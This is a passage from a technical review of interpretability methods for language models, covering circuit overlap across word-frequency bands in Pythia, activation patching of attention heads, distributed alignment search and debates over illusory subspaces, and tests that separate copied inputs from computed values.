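Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, with word lengths matched across bands. A fifth condition mixes the bands as in ordinary text. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the ACDC algorithm, which goes through a model's connections and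 removes each one whose corruption barely changes the output. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, each from a fresh sample of words, for a total of 75.

The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either circuit. The last two columns come from a test of whether connections outside the common core help only with their own band.

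| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words share little more than a third of their connections. The circuit for rare words is usually larger. But two circuits extracted for the same frequency band overlap almost as little. The difference between bands is real, since its confidence interval excludes zero in every model, but most of the mismatch comes from the search algorithm. When several routes do the same job, the algorithm has to keep only some of them, and small differences in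 the data can change which ones.

To measure the gains in the table, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections specific to one band and tested the resulting circuit on every band. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on words from the original band. Adding the same number of random connections instead produced a gain of at most 0.028.

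The added sets probably included everything outside the core, which weakens the claim about band-specific connections. In every model, the gains on a band's own words match the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the same paper finds that connections unique to one condition contribute almost nothing beyond those that most conditions share. If the added sets did include everything outside the core, the test shows that whole circuits are interchangeable but provides little evidence about the connections that only one band has.

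The other main result doesn't depend on this. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. A largely shared set of connections is therefore enough for both rare and common words.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on a band's own words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the corruption method, because it disappeared when they set the removed activations to zero. However, zeroing left the larger models barely able to do the task. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was about 5 to 7 points in the three largest models, though not statistically significant. The data are consistent with a little specialisation.

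They also patched the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, this produced the donor's target at least 94% of the time, and crossing bands made almost no difference. They interpreted this as evidence that the bands' internal representations are interchangeable. But the best layer to patch was late in every model, and in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m it was the last layer. The state there already contains the finished answer, so the patch shows only that the model outputs rare and common words in the same format. The model may still find them in different ways.

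### A control with two real mechanisms

To test whether the method can detect circuits that are not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which two mechanisms differ. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with a cue for one of two rules: copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query word, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads damaged only copying, and disabling MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers.

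In these six models, the overlap between circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (a ratio of −0.056, compared with 0.81 or more between frequency bands). The method can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between copying by attention and recall by MLPs. Two sets of attention heads that both copy would be harder to distinguish.

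A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement again found different circuits that transferred well, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.99, but it did not reproduce the larger circuits for rare words. In the copying task, however, the original models' predictions settled on the final answer later for rare words (at 78–90% of the model's depth) than for common ones (61–72%).

Two stated limits matter most for the question of modular codes. ACDC keeps or drops a connection at all token positions together, so it would not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions. The study also did not examine features inside a component. One head could receive rare and common words in separate directions and process them differently, yet still appear in both circuits. "One mechanism" here means one sufficient set of connections, which is compatible with entangled codes.

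### Heads that apply an abstract rule

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied a task in which a code has to work with arbitrary words. Each example in a prompt is a sequence of three words. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. The prompt ends with two new words, and the model has to supply the third.

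Earlier work had found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables such as A and B, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads fetch the word it stands for. Wessel copied the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. In Gemma 2-2B, this raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB.

Those donors contained the recipient's example and ended with the same two words, so donor and recipient had the same correct answer. Wessel argues that the patch did not just copy this answer, because patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 67% accuracy on ABA, while the model scores 99% on the donor prompts. This is not decisive, because a patch can copy an answer incompletely. Better evidence comes from donors with the same rule but entirely different words. Wessel calls these "shuffled-token"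 donors, although the prompts are not scrambled, and used them only for the induction heads. The table shows accuracy on prompts with one example.

| Model and rule | No patch | Random heads | Induction heads, same words | Induction heads, different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 16.5% | 9% | 70.5% | 54% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57% | 47% | 84% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 59.5% | 66.5% | 83% | 83% |
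| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 66.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 81% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 27% | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 55% | 59.5% | 86% | 68.5% |

A donor with different words can't supply the answer, so the gains in the last column must come from something like the rule itself. In Llama, the choice of words made almost no difference. With different words, Gemma kept about two-thirds of the gain on ABA, and Qwen kept about half. These two models seem to combine a reusable code for the rule with something tied to the words, or else the donor with matching words carried over part of the answer.

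Even so, the recipient's example already showed the donor's rule, so the patch only had to strengthen it. Wessel removed this help by using recipients that contained just two words and no examples. With donors that ended in the same two words, the model gave the first word in 56% of cases after an ABA patch, up from 1%, and the second in 73% after an ABB patch, up from 8%. When the donor had different words and Wessel patched only the induction heads, the rates were 23% and 36.5%. These are true hybrid answers, but they come from prompts with no competing rule. Wessel did not measure how often an ABA donor overrides examples of ABB.

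### Heads that matter but do not transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads against such competition. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It put heads through four tests:

- **Necessity:** setting the head's output to zero damages one kind of question more than the others.
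- **Decodability:** a linear probe can read the kind of question, or the operation it asks for, from the head's activation.
- **Repair:** putting the head's own activation back, in the same prompt, undoes most of the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the donor's operation.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. No head passed all four tests, and the table lists cases that passed the first three. Repair is the share of the damage undone by restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens, and the last column is the change in the log-probability of the donor's answer.

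| Model and questions | Heads | Repair | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | One in layer 0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | One in layer 0 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | One in layer 8 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | One in layer 6 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | One in layer 25 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Best five together | 98% | −0.006 |

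The Qwen head is only an apparent exception, because patching it evidently carried over general features of the donor prompt rather than the instruction to add. Moving its activation from a question about adding hours to one about subtracting them made the donor's answer about 3.4 times as likely. But Quirke also used donors that asked for the same operation as the recipient in different words, and these raised the score by 1.338, slightly more than the donors with a different operation did.

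Another control used donors with a different operation but the same answer as the recipient, such as an addition and a multiplication that both give 9. Patching a group of directions in a Qwen head that responds to comparisons raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by up to 0.222. But Quirke reports that same-answer donors could have comparable effects, so the directions may carry something about the answer instead of the operation. The patch also didn't change the model's answer to any of ten questions where it was nearly undecided.

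These failures are informative only to the extent that the method could have detected a success. In one control, adding a function vector in Qwen to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success on comparisons from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect on a prompt with an explicit opposite instruction. In another, Quirke trained three tiny transformers on addition and subtraction. In one of them, a patch to the residual stream overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random patch. The other two formed no compact state that could be moved. Neither control involved an attention head in a full-sized model with a competing request, so Quirke does not conclude that portable states are absent.

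Such patches can also fail for ordinary reasons. Most of the heads in the table are in early layers, and Variengien and Winsor found that replacing even the entire state at the last token has no effect if done at too early a layer. One head, or five, may also be too few to outweigh a request that the rest of the network still carries.

Quirke's test of two-step arithmetic avoids some of these problems because it used a direction in Qwen's residual stream instead of heads. In questions like (a + b) × c, the direction clearly separated addition from subtraction in the inner step. Adding this vector to the residual stream never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below 11% with 95% confidence. The result was the same for (a + b) + c. For the multiplication questions, however, patching hardly affected the output when switching one of the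 two operations to the other, so that failure is weaker evidence.

### Overlap, necessity and transfer

Circuits that share most of their heads may still use them differently. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the indirect-object task with a task of naming an object's colour, and reports an overlap of about 78% of attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before. The model uses this signal to avoid the repeated name in the indirect-object task, but to find the word to copy in the colour task. The signal may well have the same form in both tasks, but its effect is reversed, so it would not count as modular across them. Patching the signal from one task into the other could test this, unlike counting shared heads.

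Low overlap is also poor evidence of separate mechanisms, as the 75 copying circuits show. The city-specific heads in Pythia are therefore not necessarily evidence of different computations, even though the top contributors differ from story to story. Overlap also depends on what researchers count. They commonly score a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its components. With all of those connections, the common core in Pythia-1.4b was 85 percentage points more accurate than with only the connections that ACDC had selected.

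A component can be necessary for a behaviour on the prompts tested without being where the model works out the relevant variable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that it may only collect or amplify signals from earlier components. It may also not be specific to the task. Quirke's most important head for Qwen's arithmetic mattered while the model was producing its answer, not while it was processing the prompt. On a larger set of questions, removing the best five heads reduced the number of correct answers about as much on clock times as on arithmetic.

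Transfer is the only one of the three that tests whether a code works outside its original context, and successes are more informative than failures. Llama's induction heads could apply a rule to words that weren't in the donor. The 79 heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found could replace one explicit request with another. Both groups of heads were chosen for their effect when patched between prompts, whereas Quirke chose heads by how much damage removing them caused, then patched at most five. Running Quirke's controls on larger groups chosen by transfer would show whether the results differ because of how the models represent a request or because of how the researchers picked the heads.

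## Swapping directions inside an activation

Patching a whole head or layer is too coarse when its activation holds several features. For example, a patch meant to change an object's colour also changes its shape. Patching single neurons does not solve the problem, because the direction that represents a variable need not align with any neuron.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives −0.34 and 0.94, while (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If (0, 1) is the recipient and (1, 1) the donor, giving the recipient the donor's first input should produce "true".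 But copying the donor's first neuron value into the recipient gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The patch works if one rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation. The recipient's state becomes (0.60, 1.28), and the answer is "true". Each input had a perfectly modular code, but that code was spread over both neurons.

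### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, finds such a rotation by training. Let R be the rotation and P a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The patched state is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h(recipient) + P R h(donor)]

If k = 1, this means moving the recipient's state along a unit vector v until its projection onto v equals the donor's.

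To train R, a researcher writes down an algorithm and works out its answer for many pairs of donor and recipient, as for interchange intervention accuracy. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(algorithm's answer | recipient, h′)

The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and k, the number of coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, a version introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k.

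Researchers usually take a high score to show that the network carries out the algorithm and that the swapped subspace holds one of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the earlier matching task, whose inputs are two pairs of objects. DAS found subspaces for the two pairs' results, and swapping them produced the algorithm's answer 100% of the time. A direct search for groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where chance is about 50%. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data.

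They then looked inside the subspaces with a second rotation. In the subspace for "the first pair matches", they could not find the identity of the first object (51% accuracy), so the subspace seems to encode the relation rather than the objects. The result was different in BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "car" for "taxi". DAS again scored 100% for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, but the second rotation extracted the words from this subspace with 97–98% accuracy. The subspace that appeared to encode entailment in fact encoded the two words, so even a perfect score doesn't establish which variable a subspace encodes.

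### A path the network does not normally use

The training rewards any direction that produces the intended output, whether or not the network ordinarily uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows how this can go wrong. Their simplest network copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose that the recipient is x = 1 and the donor is x = 5:

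| Direction of the patch | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the donor's projection on v exceeds the recipient's by 4/√2. Moving the recipient's state that far along v adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The difference between the inputs comes only from h₁, but the patch affects the output only through h₂, and h₃ keeps the recipient's value. Anyone who saw only the outputs would think that v carries x just as h₃ does.

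MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the indirect-object circuit's signal for which name came first. The donor and recipient prompts contained the same two names in opposite order, and both had the same correct answer, say "Mary". A successful patch should make the model answer "John", a hybrid answer because the model gives it for neither prompt without the patch.

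They trained one direction in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. The MLP lies between the heads that send this signal and those that use it, but earlier work had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, they kept only the part that the name-mover heads can read. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead in logits each patch removed, where 100% means the two names have equal logits on average.

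| What the patch replaces | Lead removed | Hybrid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed, while the one in the residual stream keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence of anything the layer has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because a signal at that token position cannot bypass it.

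### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first argue that, by the same test, h₃, the genuine direction in the toy network, would be an illusion too. Removing the part of h₃ that does not affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

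That result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction of this hidden layer affects the output and patching that direction replaces the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network. The GPT-2 result is better supported, since 768 dimensions of the MLP's activation affect its output.

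They also argue more generally that natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful code will usually overlap with some of these directions. One can also describe the toy network's hidden layer in a rotated basis where the illusory direction takes the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but reply that in a transformer, such a basis would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, even though the two appear to have different functions.

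The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues take 4.2% hybrid answers to mean that the search found nothing, since they have seen scores of around 85% elsewhere. They add that the share of the lead removed can be misleading, because a fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead. But the lead in GPT-2 averaged about 3.5 logits, so removing 46.7% of it cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one component, even though it seldom changes the answer.

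In tests of factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found patches that did change the answer, for example making a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues have the better argument here. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model give the donor's answer.

Both sides accept the arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues' own search gave similar scores, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also found the signal spread over several heads. The combined attention output at layer 8 gave about 48% hybrid answers, while no single head gave any. The two sides still disagree about whether two parts of an activation whose effects normally cancel belong to the network's mechanism or are an artefact of the search. For the question of modular codes, the MLP direction shows in either case that later layers would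 respond to a position signal from that layer, but not that the layer normally produces one.

### States the network never produces

In the toy network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so the patched state (3, 2, 1) could never occur in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied such unnatural states more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, for example, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They proved that some swap will produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produced unnatural states in practice.

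Many of these departures are harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 has no effect on them, even if 1 never occurs with the rest of that state. Grant and colleagues count a departure as harmless when later computation gives the same result with or without it. They stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made, since a change with no effect on the output may still mislead someone studying a layer in between.

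The harmful kind activates "hidden pathways", which are units or directions that are inactive in natural runs. In one example, a network adds up three units and outputs "A" if the total is positive, and the third unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B states activates only this third unit, and the network outputs "A". Moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states makes the unit inactive again, and the network no longer outputs "A".

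A hidden pathway can also make a patch work in some contexts and fail in others. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, and a context variable. After the patch, the network switches to C once this variable exceeds 0.75, although it normally would not switch below 1. A researcher could easily mistake this failure for evidence of an entangled code when the patch itself caused it.

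Their remedy is to train the rotation to keep patched states close to natural ones. For each patch, they average natural states that have the combination of values the patch should produce. With this average as the target h*, they add a penalty to the loss:

ε[½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)]

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the score. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained rotations using only a version of the penalty. The patched states departed from natural ones by 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods scored above 99%. These rotations also worked better than those from ordinary DAS on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural states makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

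The target is the natural activation for the donor's value in the recipient's context, h(r₁, c₂) in the earlier notation. If the interaction term is nonzero, no single swap of this kind can reach all the targets exactly, so the distance that remains after training is worth reporting alongside the score.

### Maps that can fit anything

Rotations are a restricted kind of map, and the restriction is essential. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible map, including non-linear ones, between activations and variables. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, such a map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs have different hidden states in every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some state that produces it. Roughly, a sufficiently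 flexible map can decode the input from its hidden state, compute the algorithm's answer and select a state that produces this answer.

With an unrestricted map, a swap can succeed even when the original code is not modular. For example, the map could take the code with nine directions for nine coloured shapes and send its nine states to a three-by-three grid, with colour along one axis and shape along the other. Swapping the colour coordinate and mapping back would give the right state every time, although the original code has no shared direction for any colour.

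Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map scored over 80% on a network with random weights. On indirect-object sentences, flexible maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, even though the two smallest never learn the task. With linear maps, the score rose with the model's ability at the task and came close to 100% only after full training.

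Linear maps may also partly learn the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Geiger and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they ran DAS on untrained networks. Its accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but improved when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input.

The learned map scored poorly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues still see a dilemma, because researchers who use only linear maps may miss non-linear codes, while those who allow other maps have no principled limit on which to allow. The first risk looks smaller in practice for language models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear code for a causal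 variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such codes. Restricting a test of modularity to linear maps also loses little, because a modular code moves the activation by a fixed vector.

### Random networks and rival algorithms

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for a similar check on neural networks by running the whole analysis on a network with no relevant mechanism.

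The simplest baseline is the same architecture with random weights. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Each baseline rules out a different explanation. The GPT-2 experiment with random MLP weights was one such test, and the direction in the MLP failed it. Twenty random networks can be enough, because if the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

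However, beating a random network is a low bar. According to the same paper, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, so a high score for one algorithm does not rule out a high score for a rival. In BERT, for instance, an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first sentence's word scored up to 96%, while the one that stores the entailment relation scored up to 100%. Each figure is the best of three runs, and a gap of a few points between them is weak grounds for choosing one algorithm over the other. Sampling adds uncertainty because researchers usually estimate the score from randomly chosen inputs, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out.

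### When a subspace is evidence for a modular variable

A subspace found by search is good evidence only if the search had little freedom and the subspace was tested in contexts not used in training. The map should be linear, the subspace should be small, and the same subspace should work in every context. Fitting a separate subspace for each language or task would show only that the network encodes the variable in some way for each one. The residual stream is the safest place to search. In an MLP, the effect should remain after removing directions that later layers ignore, and the same search should fail when the layer's weights are random.

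Testing a subspace on new examples from the same templates guards against memorising but shows little about whether it works in other contexts. Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2's residual stream also worked with new names, objects, places and templates, although every sentence still described someone giving something to someone else. A stronger test is to learn the subspace in some kinds of context and look for hybrid answers in others. The patches between addition and months in Llama came close to this, because training could not have rewarded a direction for transferring between the two tasks.

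If a subspace fails in a new context, the code may be entangled, the rotation may have overfitted, or the patch may have activated a hidden pathway. Training a second rotation in the new context can help distinguish these explanations. If each rotation works only in its own context and the two find clearly different subspaces, the form of the code has probably changed. If the second rotation works in both contexts, the problem was in the first search. Comparing the patched states with natural ones for the same combination of values would then show whether the failed patches had pushed the activations outside their natural range.

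## When the patched model gives an unexpected answer

In the invented results for 100 pairs of prompts, 30 patched runs did not give the hybrid answer. An entangled code could produce these outputs, but so could at least five other causes, all of which can occur in a network with modular codes.

| Explanation | Typical output | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The code is entangled with its context | Varies with the pairing of donor and recipient contexts | Compare donors from the recipient's own context with donors from other contexts |
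| Several mechanisms disagree | Answers scattered over a few candidates | Choose prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer |
| The patch copied a finished answer or an input | Often the donor's answer | Use a donor whose answer does not occur in the recipient prompt, or remove the copy before patching |
| Backup components restore the old answer | Recipient's answer, or a weakened preference for the new one | Repeat the patch with the suspected backups held at their unpatched outputs |
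| Other positions also hold the variable | Recipient's answer | Patch all the positions together |
| The patch creates a state the model never meets | Noise, nothing, or an unrelated answer | Patch in random vectors of the same length, and compare patched states with natural ones |

One control narrows this list quickly. The researcher runs an ordinary prompt that combines the donor's request with the recipient's context, then copies its activation into the recipient at the same layer and position. This activation is what an ideal patch would supply. If the model still gives the recipient's answer, the way the donor's activation encodes the request did not cause the failure. Either the request does not act through this position at this layer, or something else overrides it.

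If the ideal activation produces the hybrid answer and the original donor's does not, the difference between the two activations affects the model's answer. That difference could be an interaction term, but it could also be a finished answer, or several signals that agree in an ordinary prompt and conflict in a patched one.

### Several mechanisms that disagree

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied conflicts of this kind in prompts made of clauses like "Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one person. In one prompt, the clauses pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. Earlier work had suggested that models answer by position, first working out that Tim is in the fourth clause and then fetching the food or drink from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence for three routes:

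- The positional route uses the place of the clause ("fourth").
- The lexical route uses the name in the question ("Tim") and looks for the clause that contains it.
- The reflexive route uses a pointer to the answer itself ("tea") and looks for that word in the prompt.

The reflexive route is indirect because a transformer's tokens can only receive information from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", nothing about tea can reach the token "Tim", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked for tea. It has to get a pointer to "Tim" first and then follow it.

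In an ordinary prompt all three routes lead to the same word, so the researchers built donors that separate them. One donor pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. If its state at the last token replaces the recipient's, the predictions are:

| Route | What the donor's state supplies | Answer in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second clause | Jam |
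| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | Tea |

The main experiments used lists of 20 clauses. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the positional route almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the other two routes contributed more. The reflexive route dominated when the requested word came first in its clause, and the lexical route dominated when it came last. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the clause indicated by the positional signal. Someone who tested only for position would have counted all of these as failures, although many were near misses caused by an imprecise positional signal.

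Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the whole distribution of answers. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the clauses to which the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point. The score of the word in clause i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two routes each raise the score of a single clause. Each route's weight also depends on the clause's position in the list.

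The researchers fitted this formula to part of the 8,000 possible combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, with 150 patches for each. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. The formula scored about 0.95 on combinations left out of the fitting. A version that used only position and put all the probability on one clause scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly over all the clauses. A version that used all three routes but gave the positional signal no width scored 0.85.

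The 0.95 describes averages over 150 patches, so it doesn't explain why one particular patch gave the answer it did. The three signals are also not fully independent. The lexical signal had more effect when it pointed near the positional signal's clause, and less when it pointed near the reflexive signal's. This is a form of entanglement by the definition used here, because the effect of the code for "Ann" depends on the other signals. Still, a formula that adds the three signals captures most of the behaviour.

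The reflexive prediction, "pie", is also the donor's answer, so the patch might just have copied a finished answer. To check, the researchers changed the donor so that Ann loves cod, a word that does not occur in the recipient. The state from the same layer no longer produced the donor's answer. The state from one layer later did produce "cod", so the model was able to output a word missing from its prompt. The earlier state must have contained a pointer whose target was missing from the recipient.

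A mixed output can also come from a single code with two parts. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) divides a model's code for a number into a part that directly affects the digit being written and a part that does not, and takes each part from a different donor. When the donors' numbers began with the same digit, the model wrote that digit with a probability of about 0.96, but the second part changed how the number continued, which scoring only the first token would not have shown.

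### Copied inputs and computed values

A donor's state can also contain traces of the donor's inputs. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed only in one digit and found a trace of the digit at the last token in four language models. Even the colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace. A swap meant to change a computed value may therefore act through a copy of one of the numbers used to compute it.

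Merin tested this in Qwen2.5-7B on problems in which b is the sum or difference of two digits, and a is the sum or difference of b and a third number, k. In one version, the model writes b and then a. When Merin swapped the directions that encode b between two prompts at the end of the equation for b, the model wrote the donor's b in 30% of pairs. This fell to 2% when Merin left the copied digit's directions out of the swap. Swapping only the copied digit's directions changed the written b in 96% of pairs, as often as replacing the whole state. So at that token, the model was mostly passing on a digit rather than a finished b.

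A copied digit can even produce the hybrid answer. Take the recipient "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2" and the donor "a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1". Both have the answer 6, and the hybrid answer, which combines the recipient's k with the donor's b, is 1 + 4 = 5. On pairs like this, with no written steps, replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation gave the hybrid answer 87% of the time. Replacing only the copied digit gave it 88% of the time, and replacing b's directions without the copies gave it only 4% of the time, so the 87% is not strong evidence of a reusable code for b.

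A result of 2% or 4% means little unless the method can detect a computed value when one exists. Merin's best positive control uses prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the model never writes the country. Swapping the 24 country directions at the city's last token made the model name the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, a gain of 0.79 over a random subspace. Swapping the directions for the copied city name had no effect. Because each country has one capital, the swapped directions might encode the capital instead of the country, but the model would have had to work out either one from the city's name.

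The same experiment shows how a failed patch can mislead. From layer 12 onward, a simple readout at the prompt's last token identified the country at least 92% of the time. Yet swapping the country's directions there never changed the answer, and neither did replacing the whole state at any layer up to 20. Later layers use the country from the city's token, not from the last token, so a researcher who patched only the last token might wrongly conclude that those layers can't use the donor's code.

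### Telling a computation from a mixture

If a probe can read a + b from a state, the network may have computed the sum, or the state may contain a generic mixture of a and b. For example, the state could have a separate direction for every pair of digits. A probe could then read any function of the two digits, including a − b, just as it can read "red" from the nine-direction code for coloured shapes.

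Merin's operation-swap test uses word problems in two versions, such as one where a friend "gave her" more stickers and one where the friend "took" them. It removes whatever the separate inputs explain, then measures how much of the remaining variance the sum and the difference each explain:

D₊ = share for a + b − share for a − b, on addition problems

D₋ = share for a − b − share for a + b, on subtraction problems

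I = (D₊ + D₋)/2

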